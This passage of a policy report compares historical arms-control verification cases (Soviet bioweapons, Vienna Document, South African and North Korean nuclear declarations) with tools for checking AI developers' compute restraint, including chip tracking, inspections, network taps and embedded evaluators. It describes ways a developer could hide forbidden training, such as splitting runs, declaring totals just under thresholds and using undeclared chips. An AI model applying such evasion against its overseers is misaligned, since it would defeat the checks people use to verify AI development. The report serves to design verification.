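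Visits after the defections helped only partly. American and British teams visited nonmilitary sites in Russia between 1991 and 1994, and found a large infrastructure with links to the military and no commercial purpose. But Russia kept its military laboratories closed. It wanted to agree on detailed rules and definitions first, and demanded access to American military medical laboratories overseas in return. In May 1996, four years after Yeltsin's admission, no Western visitor had entered them. American officials also complained that Russia's 1992 report on the old program revealed less in some respects than the Soviet report of 1988.

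The Soviet program also benefited from American restraint and openness. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty existed, and the United States destroyed its stocks. It invited senior Soviet officials to see the converted facilities, but they dismissed the offer. Leitenberg notes that most of the Soviet laboratories that violated the treaty date from after the American program had closed, and he suggests in his slides that Moscow saw a chance for unilateral advantage. One small Soviet bomb for spreading germs was adapted almost directly from an American design, and the US Department of Defense had included such designs in documents it published in 1963 and declassified in 1974. This is a real case of the problem raised in *AI 2040*, in which a covert project uses what an open one has published.

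However, CISSM describes an American operation that fed Moscow false information, including that the United States had kept a secret weapons program after 1969. This could have given Soviet leaders a reason to cheat, but according to the slides, none of the available documents from the Soviet leadership mention it.

### The 1991 argument for openness

While the Soviet program was still running, Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky argued that openness could be the main way to check compliance with the treaty. Meselson was a Harvard biochemist, and Mokulsky worked at the Soviet Academy of Sciences. They reasoned that no country could make germ weapons openly, so a laboratory that showed it had no secrets would also show that it was complying. Confirming openness might even be easier than checking a long list of technical indicators.

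Besides better forms, Meselson and colleagues wanted visitors to be able to enter any part of a declared laboratory and talk to anyone who worked there. Foreign scientists and safety officers would take jobs there for long periods and bring their families. This arrangement resembles the embedded evaluators some AI companies have begun to admit. Meselson and colleagues also thought that members should consider short-notice inspections once negotiators had settled similar rules for chemical weapons.

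Their article was highly skeptical of the American accusations against Moscow. They were right to doubt that the Soviet Union had supplied toxins for use in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. The yellow spots that witnesses in Southeast Asia had reported turned out to be bee droppings. But the other accusation was true. The United States had blamed a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk on a leak from the military site that later appeared in the Soviet reports. The outbreak killed at least 64 people, and Soviet doctors blamed contaminated meat. In 1992, after 13 years of official statements had failed to settle the cause, Meselson led a team to the city. The team settled it by mapping where the victims had been, which showed that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

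The argument is sound for places that visitors can enter freely, but it doesn't apply to sites missing from the list. It may also be weaker for AI, because a machine for filling bombs with anthrax has no innocent use, whereas a forbidden training run uses the same chips as a permitted one.

The treaty's members have still not agreed on any verification system. They were arguing in August about changes to the reports, including a Russian proposal to cover military laboratories abroad, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Some delegates had told Shearer and colleagues that this proposal was politically motivated. The working group's last scheduled session runs from December 7 to 11, 2026, and any agreement would then go to a conference of all members in 2027.

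### Restraint by matching announcements

The nuclear powers also tried restraint without verification. On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for use on or near a battlefield, from its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar pledges, and Yeltsin extended them in January 1992. These announcements, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, were not legally binding and did not require inspections or exchanges of data.

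The unchecked pledges that the United States and the Soviet Union made in 1991 achieved a lot quickly. The United States brought its ground-launched tactical weapons home from Europe and Asia by mid-1992 and finished dismantling the warheads, about 2,000 in all, in 2003. Russia moved thousands of tactical warheads out of the other former Soviet republics by May 1992. By contrast, the strategic arms treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991 had taken nine years to negotiate.

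Both governments had good reasons to act anyway. The Soviet Union was falling apart, and neither Washington nor Moscow wanted small, portable warheads scattered across a dozen new countries. The American army had little use left for nuclear shells designed to stop a Soviet advance through Germany. Neither side would have gained much by cheating, and both still had thousands of long-range weapons if the other did. The case therefore shows that parties may restrain themselves without verification when they already want to. It is much weaker evidence that an unverified promise would hold if one of them preferred to break it.

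Whether Russia kept all its promises remains disputed. Yeltsin promised to destroy half of the warheads for air-defense missiles, half of those for tactical aircraft and a third of those for naval weapons. Russia later said it had reduced its tactical arsenal by three-quarters. The US State Department concluded in 2020 that Russia was not keeping all its commitments. Moscow regards the initiatives as goodwill gestures that created no obligations.

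The dispute has lasted so long partly because Russia never published the number of warheads it started with. Outside estimates for 1991 ranged from about 12,000 to almost 22,000. A cut of three-quarters would leave about 3,000 warheads if the lower figure is right and about 5,500 if the higher one is. Satellites can't settle the question, because warheads are small and sit in guarded bunkers.

Anthropic's delay also lacks a public baseline, and OpenAI's similar announcement within hours resembles the exchange between Bush and Gorbachev. Matching announcements can start restraint faster than any treaty, but 35 years of experience with the nuclear announcements suggests that doubts about the baseline don't go away by themselves.

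### The Vienna Document

European governments combined published data with inspections in the Vienna Document, which they first adopted in 1990 and last revised in 2011. It applies to the forces that the 57 OSCE countries keep in Europe and Central Asia. Every December, each country tells the others how many troops and major weapons it has and where its units are. Each country must also announce large exercises at least 42 days in advance and invite observers if 13,000 or more troops take part.

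Any member can test this information by sending up to four inspectors to a chosen area in another country. It gives 36 hours' notice, and the inspectors may spend 48 hours inspecting the area by land or air. It can also visit individual units to compare them with the December figures. A country must accept three inspections a year. It can't refuse a request because it dislikes the timing, but it may keep inspectors out of sensitive sites.

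The right to inspect gives each country a reason to be careful with its figures, because another government may check them by counting the tanks. It also makes a refusal more informative. In March 2014, about 30 countries sent unarmed military observers to Ukraine under the Vienna Document, and armed men stopped them from entering Crimea. The observers could not see what was happening there, but the roadblock was evidence that Russia's account of an ordinary local uprising was false.

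Russia found ways around the rules without openly breaking them. The 42 days' notice does not apply to exercises that come as a surprise to the troops taking part, so Russia held very large ones without notice. It could also describe one big exercise as several small ones under separate commanders. For Zapad 2017, a joint exercise with Belarus, the two governments announced 12,700 troops, 300 below the number that would have required them to invite observers. Western governments put the true figure several times higher. AI developers would be tempted to evade a compute threshold in the same ways, by describing one large training run as several or declaring a total just below the threshold.

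The quota made this easier, because three inspections a year cannot cover a country the size of Russia. Every inspection counts toward the limit, even one by a friendly government that isn't looking for anything.

In February 2022 Ukraine used a formal procedure in the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain the forces massing near its borders. Russia didn't answer and invaded less than two weeks later. Western governments already knew about the buildup from satellites and other intelligence. The procedure made Russia's silence conspicuous, but no other country had promised to act if Russia didn't answer.

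### Reconstructing South Africa's uranium production

South Africa is the best example of old records helping to establish the truth. It secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That autumn it gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material, a list of its nuclear material. The list included the uranium but left out the bombs. The treaty required South Africa to declare the material it still had, but not its past weapons program.

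The agency's members asked it to find out whether the list was complete, so inspectors had to estimate how much weapons-grade uranium the country could ever have made and compare this with what it had declared. They went through years of daily operating records from the enrichment plant at Valindaba, near Pretoria, interviewed people who had worked there and measured the remaining material.

The calculation works because uranium atoms don't disappear. Natural uranium contains 0.711 percent uranium-235, the isotope needed for bombs. An enrichment plant divides the uranium it receives into a small enriched product and a large amount of waste, so the uranium-235 in the product and the waste must add up to the amount that came in.

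Suppose a plant has processed 100,000 kilograms of natural uranium, which contains 711 kilograms of uranium-235. The owner declares 300 kilograms of product at 90 percent, containing 270 kilograms of uranium-235. If the remaining 99,700 kilograms of waste is 0.40 percent uranium-235, it holds another 399 kilograms. That leaves 42 kilograms unexplained, which is most of what a simple bomb requires. But if the waste is really 0.44 percent uranium-235, it holds 439 kilograms, and the gap falls to 2 kilograms. A small error in measuring the waste can therefore make most of a bomb's uranium appear to be missing. Similarly, a small error in chip efficiency can hide a training run in records of computing use.

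The inspectors' first calculations did not balance either, and they needed more records and measurements to resolve the discrepancies. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about the bombs and invited the agency to visit any site it had a reason to see. Inspectors went to the building where engineers had assembled the weapons, examined records of their dismantling, and watched workers make two underground test shafts in the Kalahari Desert unusable. The agency concluded that the declared amount of weapons-grade uranium was consistent with what the plant could have produced, and found no sign that anything was missing.

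It did not claim certainty. Officials had destroyed the bomb designs and many other documents before the announcement, and no inspection can prove that a country has no hidden stock. South Africa was also unusually willing to cooperate, because it had already decided to give up its weapons and wanted other governments to believe it. The case therefore doesn't show how well the method would work against a government that wanted to mislead inspectors.

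AI developers' records are harder to check against the finished product than uranium records are. The laws of physics fix how much uranium-235 comes out of a plant, but the computing needed for a given result depends on how good the developer's methods are, so an outsider can't infer the computing used from the finished model nearly as precisely.

### Testing North Korea's declarations

In May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material. It said it had extracted plutonium only once, in 1990, from a few damaged fuel rods. The declared amount was about 90 grams, far less than the several kilograms a bomb takes.

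Inspectors visited the plant at Yongbyon where the extraction had taken place and wiped surfaces with cloths to collect traces of plutonium. Such traces can be used to date the extraction because one form of plutonium, plutonium-241, turns into another element, americium. Half of it does so in about 14 years. Chemists remove the americium when they extract the plutonium, so any americium in the traces formed afterward. About 5 percent of the plutonium-241 will have turned into americium after one year, and 13 or 14 percent after three.

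If North Korea had extracted plutonium only once, all the samples should have been the same age, but their ages differed. The analysis indicated that it had extracted plutonium at least three times between 1989 and 1991. The waste it presented as left over from the extraction did not match the plutonium either.

This proved that the declaration was false but didn't show whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing. To find out, the inspectors wanted to see two sites that American satellite photographs suggested were hidden waste stores. North Korea refused and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

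In May 2008, during talks with the United States and four other countries, North Korea gave an American diplomat 18,822 pages of operating records from its reactor and plutonium plant, some dating from 1986. This may be the largest set of raw records any government has given an adversary to support a claim about its weapons. In June North Korea declared less than 40 kilograms of plutonium in total, within the range American analysts considered possible.

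The records could help experts test that total. If the logs gave the reactor's power on every day it ran, for example, physicists could calculate how much plutonium had formed in its fuel. But the operators might have falsified the logs, and inspectors would have needed samples from the reactor and the waste to rule this out. North Korea would not agree in writing to sampling, and the talks collapsed in December.

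The pages also left out an entire program. North Korea denied that it was enriching uranium, which is a separate route to a bomb. The 18,822 pages covered only plutonium, so even if they were genuine, their contents could not have revealed an enrichment program. American officials told reporters, however, that the paper itself carried traces of highly enriched uranium. In November 2010, the North Koreans showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a modern hall that they said held 2,000 uranium centrifuges.

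### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the party disclosed | Who could check it | What the disclosures missed | How the truth emerged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological reports, from 1987 | Laboratories, outbreaks and publications | Other members could read the reports but not demand entry | The purpose of some sites and the existence of others | Defectors, then an official admission |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, from 1991 | Promises, and later some percentages | Nobody, apart from intelligence agencies | Russia's starting number of tactical warheads | It is still disputed |
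| Vienna Document, from 1990 | Yearly figures on forces, and notice of exercises | Any member, within a small quota | The full size of some Russian exercises | Satellites and other intelligence, with some help from inspections |
| South Africa, from 1991 | Its stock of uranium and years of operating records, then the bomb program | IAEA inspectors with very wide access | The first list did not mention the bombs | The president's admission, which inspectors then tested |
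| North Korea, 1992 | A list of nuclear material | IAEA inspectors, at declared sites only | At least two rounds of plutonium extraction | Samples from the plant |
| North Korea, 2008 | 18,822 pages of reactor and plutonium records | American experts, without the sampling they wanted | Uranium enrichment | Traces on the paper, then a visit in 2010 |

Records were most useful when inspectors could compare them with something physical that the government could not easily alter, such as the uranium in South Africa's waste. The government's attitude mattered at least as much. The IAEA inspected both South Africa and North Korea in 1992, and its investigation succeeded in South Africa, where the government wanted it to. The volume of records doesn't explain the differences between the cases, since North Korea's archive was huge and still left out one of its two routes to a bomb.

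We can't infer from these six cases how often concealment fails, because a government that has successfully hidden a program does not appear in the table. If ten governments had cheated and only six had been caught, a historian would know of just those six and might conclude that cheating never works. The table also leaves out most honest governments, because historians have little reason to write about a country that has filed accurate biological reports since 1987. As a result, the table probably makes declarations look less truthful than they usually are.

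The date of a comparison also matters. In 1991, Meselson and colleagues singled out the biological reports as an especially noteworthy part of the treaty's progress, although the Soviet Union had by then been filing false ones for four years.

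## Combining published records with outside checks

Inspectors in South Africa could compare the government's records with uranium that the government couldn't easily alter. AI developers leave no comparable material behind, but they need chips, buildings, electricity and staff. Outsiders can look for all of these without relying on what a developer publishes.

### Finding chips and data centers

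Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so governments can compare the number sold with the number that owners can account for. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be more reliable than searching for secret data centers, because a cheater could spread one training run over several modest sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. The comparison requires sales and customs records but no access to the developer. Governments can already do this in part, though smuggled chips and old sales are hard to trace. A complete comparison would also require China to share figures for the chips it makes.

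Suppose manufacturers have sold a million chips and the owners can account for 985,000, or 98.5 percent, the share that the AI Futures Project thinks governments could track down. The missing 15,000 may be broken or in a secret data center. If each can perform 4×10^14 useful operations per second, together they could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 193 days. Comparing sales with what owners can account for therefore limits the speed of a hidden project but doesn't rule one out.

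Satellites can find large data centers without anyone's permission. If each chip, including its share of the cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, a site with 100,000 chips needs 140 megawatts, and its power lines and cooling equipment are hard to hide. A site with 1,000 chips needs 1.4 megawatts and could fit inside an ordinary factory. Harack and colleagues therefore expect such methods to show a country's activities in broad terms, such as its investment in chips and power.

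Intelligence agencies can also intercept communications and recruit informants, which is one of the few ways to learn about a military program. IFP expects agencies to play a large role if governments make a deal before better technical tools exist, much as they support the IAEA's investigations by tracking nuclear material. It urges American agencies to make foreign computing a priority, which suggests their current coverage is not good enough. Intelligence findings may also be hard to use in a public dispute because agencies protect their sources.

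### Looking inside a data center

Inspections of data centers could start as soon as the owners agreed to them. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none leave. Chips might eventually report their locations by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometers of the server. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could send the reply from another machine, so this method needs more secure chips.

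Counting chips does not reveal how they are used. Power meters might help, because training and inference draw electricity in different patterns, but Scher and Thiergart doubt this would work against a state trying to disguise its training.

They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer customers mostly send text. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within each group of 128 chips but only slow ones between groups. This would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the developer's code. At the speed assumed above, one isolated group would take about 62 years to perform 10^26 FLOP but only 226 days to perform 10^24, so the method is much better suited to limiting frontier training than small runs.

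Recomputation by itself can test only the work that a developer has logged, so engineers are also trying to combine it with network monitoring. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, describes its pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The pilot uses network taps, which copy the traffic passing through a cable, and DiFR, a method of comparing a model's output with what a trusted copy would have produced. If the taps recorded traffic that the logged work could not explain, a checker would know that the log was incomplete.

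Lucid Computing, a startup, is running a testbed on racks of Nvidia H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification tools. The team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This is sensible because a company that designed its own tests might choose easy ones. Both projects are still tiny compared with a frontier data center, and the tools Amodo describes are still in development and not ready for inspectors to use.

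Another approach would let a developer prove which model it is running. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system in which a developer commits to a model and then proves that a given answer came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with pacing rules. They would be useful if an agreement allowed only approved models to serve customers, but they can't reveal a model that the developer never mentions. They also have a high overhead, which Pogorelec (2026) puts at 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. If that is all extra computing, proving one answer in a hundred would increase total computing by about 70 to 95 percent.

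IFP also describes AI inspectors, trusted systems that would read a developer's secrets, report only whether the developer had broken the agreement, and then erase their memory. This would provide some of the benefits of publication without exposing the secrets. But most of the promising technologies do not yet have working prototypes, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people work on technical AI verification. Hardware is also a bottleneck, since one rack-scale system can cost over $3 million.

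### Whistleblowers and embedded evaluators

People can reveal things that instruments would miss, for example, that a supposedly permitted experiment was the start of a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to work well for checking many kinds of claims. Both are possible now, but whistleblowers need legal protection and somewhere safe to report. An American engineer could hardly take evidence of cheating to Beijing, so an agreement would need a channel that both governments accepted.

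Embedded evaluators don't have to wait for an employee to come forward. In September, Amodei called them "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments." The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic does not pay METR for this. OpenAI had not yet announced a similar plan.

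Anthropic chose evaluators over publication because, it says, it can't share everything publicly when some information is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information." For radical transparency to replace verification, developers would have to publish that information, because outsiders would need it to check most promises of restraint.

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can demand redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

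METR's review of Anthropic this autumn shows how much difference private access can make. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the review lasted more than eleven weeks and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, including training compute figures. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. But METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which they would not if Anthropic had edited its own report.

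The review also exposed a difference between two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was significantly speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public version sounded more certain than the private one, though it wasn't necessarily false.

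Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and acknowledges that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. This is especially serious for a promise of restraint, because a developer could remove its evaluators just before starting a forbidden run, although their sudden departure would be a warning. Amodei now proposes making embedded evaluators part of AI legislation, which would take that choice away from the company.

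Anthropic has made a different arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, but nobody has set standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

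Evaluators chosen by an American company are also unlikely to satisfy the Chinese government. Even evaluators both countries trusted could miss a project that most of the company's own staff didn't know about. At the Soviet virus institute Vector, for example, most employees officially didn't know about such a project.

| Check | What it can detect | Access it needs | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
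| Chip supply records | Chips that nobody has declared | Records from manufacturers, sellers and customs | Partly usable; weak on smuggled chips and old sales |
| Satellite and power data | Large undeclared data centers | None for satellite images; utility or meter readings for power | Usable for large sites |
| Data center inspection | Missing or extra chips at known sites | Entry to the building | Usable once the owner agrees |
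| Network monitoring | Unlogged work, or chips training together | Devices attached to the cables | Small pilots |
| Recomputation | False entries in a log | Weights, data and a computer that both sides trust | Works on small models; expensive at frontier scale |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden projects and false descriptions | Legal protection and a safe channel | Usable, but unpredictable |
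| Intelligence | Secret sites, including military ones | No permission from the other side | Usable; coverage is secret and probably uneven |
| Embedded evaluators | Misleading claims and undisclosed work within a company | Access like an employee's | Working at Anthropic, without common standards |

### What the Oxford and MIRI studies consider feasible

In a study written at Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues deliberately made the problem hard. They assumed that developers could train models across many scattered data centers with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms might improve quickly. They also assumed that militaries and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work too.

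On these assumptions, they conclude that states can't verify compliance with rules for data-center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They propose installing simple verification hardware in data centers and building a separate data center, checked by both sides, where computers could test sensitive records without exposing them. Even after five years, they are unsure whether states could verify compliance with an agreement on detecting AI emergencies, and they expect only limited verification of rules for AI-enabled weapons.

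Scher and Thiergart, in a study from MIRI, are more optimistic about the near future. They think governments could probably verify many AI agreements very soon if they had to, although most of the tools in their study require years of research. The two teams differ mainly in how much access they expect governments to grant. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will and would use intrusive inspections to make up for missing technology, while Harack and colleagues look for methods that secretive states could accept. IFP likewise expects a reliable agreement today to require large-scale inspections or even closing data centers.

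MIRI's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), shows how much checking a strict limit would need. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The authors chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

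The draft allows training runs of up to 10^24 FLOP. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 chips could complete a run of that size in about 29 days, and 100,000 chips could in theory do so in seven hours. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing, and Marin's current public run is 2.7 times the limit. The largest training run conducted in the open would therefore be illegal under the draft, even if its developers reported it honestly.

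Small gaps in the evidence matter much more at this scale. The unexplained 5 percent in the hypothetical computing ledger was minor compared with a 10^26 FLOP threshold, but it could cover seven runs of 10^24 FLOP. The 15,000 chips missing from the sales records could complete one such run in two days.

The draft therefore adds outside checks to developers' reports. Governments would find existing chips, move them to monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. They would combine mandatory reporting with intelligence, power data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which one party demands to see a site it suspects. The draft would also ban research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and interviews would be one way to check compliance.

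### How far a clean record should reassure

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, can show how much these checks are worth. As an illustration, suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a developer is cheating. Suppose also that cheaters produce clean public records 90 percent of the time, because they usually leave out the forbidden work, and that honest developers produce them 98 percent of the time, because a few make mistakes.

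Among 1,000 such developers, 200 are cheating, and 180 of those look clean. Of the 800 honest ones, 784 look clean. Cheaters therefore make up 180 of the 964 developers with clean records, or about 19 percent. That is close to the 20 percent among all developers, so the official learns almost nothing from a clean record.

Now suppose the official relies on an outside check that only 30 percent of cheaters pass, while 98 percent of honest developers still do. Then 60 cheaters and 784 honest developers pass, and the chance that a developer who passes is cheating falls to about 7 percent.

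| Evidence | Chance of cheating after a clean result | Chance of cheating after a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Public records | 19% | 56% |
| Outside check | 7% | 90% |

Public records are more informative when they contain a problem, which is a good reason to read them. But if the official already has a clean result from the outside check, clean public records lower the chance of cheating only from 7.1 to 6.6 percent, assuming the two kinds of evidence are independent. A clean result from a second outside check as good as the first would lower it to about 2 percent, but only if the second check could catch what the first one missed. An inspector and a network tap at the same declared building would both miss a secret site, but chip sales records might reveal it.

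### Dividing the work

Published records can reduce the work an outside check requires, though they may add little evidence once that check is in place. Suppose a developer lists the chips in each of its 100 data halls, and the entries for ten halls are false. Inspectors who visit 25 halls at random have a 95 percent chance of reaching at least one of those ten. Without the list, they would have to count the chips in all 100 halls to learn the total. Even with the list, they would need the right to enter any hall, since otherwise the developer could steer them away from the halls with false entries.

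How much publication helps depends on what the developer or government has promised.

| Restraint | What publication does | Outside check still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing a model's general release | Replaces inspection, because customers can see whether the model is available | None, unless the promise also covers private customers |
| Starting a named training run after a certain date | Makes the check cheaper, because a public random number can date the run | A search for other runs on the same or different chips |
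| Waiting before using a new model for research | Makes the check cheaper by listing who used it and when | An evaluator who can find out what the users were doing |
| Staying under a compute limit at declared sites | Makes the check cheaper by showing inspectors what to count and recompute | Inspections, network monitoring and recomputation |
| Staying under a compute limit across a whole country | Adds nothing to the search for undeclared sites | Chip supply records, satellites and intelligence |
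| Avoiding a kind of research | Makes acknowledged projects cheaper to review; adds nothing on hidden ones | Interviews, whistleblowers and embedded evaluators |
| Limiting military AI | Adds nothing, because the public records don't cover it | Intelligence, and whatever access the governments negotiate |

Publication replaces inspection only in the first row, because the promise there concerns something already public. For the compute limits, a developer could publish its chip counts and totals while inspectors examined the sensitive logs in private.

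### Using records before a treaty

Publication could be most useful in the next few years, while governments lack better tools. A developer could publish an opening declaration today, listing its data centers, chips and largest recent training runs. If negotiations began in 2028, governments would have a dated baseline from before anyone knew the terms of the agreement. That would avoid some of the trouble over Russia's tactical warheads, whose starting number nobody outside Russia ever learned.

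A developer might understate its number of chips in advance to hide some later. But the first figure would be difficult to withdraw, and chip sales records might show that it was false. Inspectors should therefore treat the opening declaration as a set of claims to test, much as the IAEA treated South Africa's first list of nuclear material.

Developers could also use these years to try out reporting formats. Cotra notes that by late September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. If both had filled in the same form with the old rate, the new rate and the date of the change, outsiders could have compared the two slowdowns. Such forms would also help engineers. Some verification tools work for only one claim, such as that certain chips are doing no training, so Amodo asks companies and governments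 which claims matter most to them.

A trial should include deliberate cheating. IFP proposes a contest in which teams receive small computing clusters, sign mock agreements, and win prizes for breaking the agreements undetected or for proving that another team broke them. Organizers could require each team to publish its records in a common format and then count how often readers noticed a violation.

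The results would help replace the invented numbers in the Bayesian example with measured ones. If readers caught eight of 20 planted violations, for example, a cheater's records would look clean 60 percent of the time instead of 90, and seeing clean records would lower the estimated chance of cheating from 20 percent to about 13 percent. That would still be too high for many purposes, but the reduction would show that a better format was worth having.

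### A procedure for an official offered records instead of inspection

An official who receives such an offer could proceed in this order.

1. **Get the promise in writing.** It should specify the activity, size limit, sites and dates.
2. **Work out how a cheater would break it.** If the cheater could use a site, a set of chips or a government program that the records don't cover, keep the check most likely to find it, however good the records are.
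3. **Test what is there.** Confirm the dates, have an independent laboratory recompute a random sample, and compare the totals with something the developer doesn't control, such as chip sales or electricity use.
4. **Check the timing.** If the records arrive too late for a response, they can't replace an inspection that would have caught the violation sooner.
5. **Decide how much risk is tolerable.** In the Bayesian example, an official who could accept a 10 percent chance of cheating should reject the public records and accept the outside check.
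6. **Give up only what the records make unnecessary.** A reliable list of chips might justify visiting 25 halls instead of 100, but not giving up the right to choose which 25.

If the developer withholds a record, the official should ask for its date, how much computing was involved and why it was withheld, with a deadline of perhaps seven days. An evaluator accepted by both sides could read the record in private and state whether it changes the conclusion. METR's reports on Anthropic show that an evaluator can do this without revealing the confidential material.

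If the developer refuses that too, the official should assume for planning purposes that it used all the computing it won't account for on the forbidden activity. Suppose the missing record covers 2×10^24 FLOP. If the limit is 10^26 FLOP per model, that is 2 percent of the limit, and the official can probably accept the gap unless such gaps accumulate. Under MIRI's proposed limit, the same amount is enough for two runs of the maximum legal size or one illegal run, so the official should insist on an inspection. If the developer won't allow one, the official should report that its compliance is unverified, without accusing it of cheating. The official's government should then no longer base its own restraint on that developer's promise.
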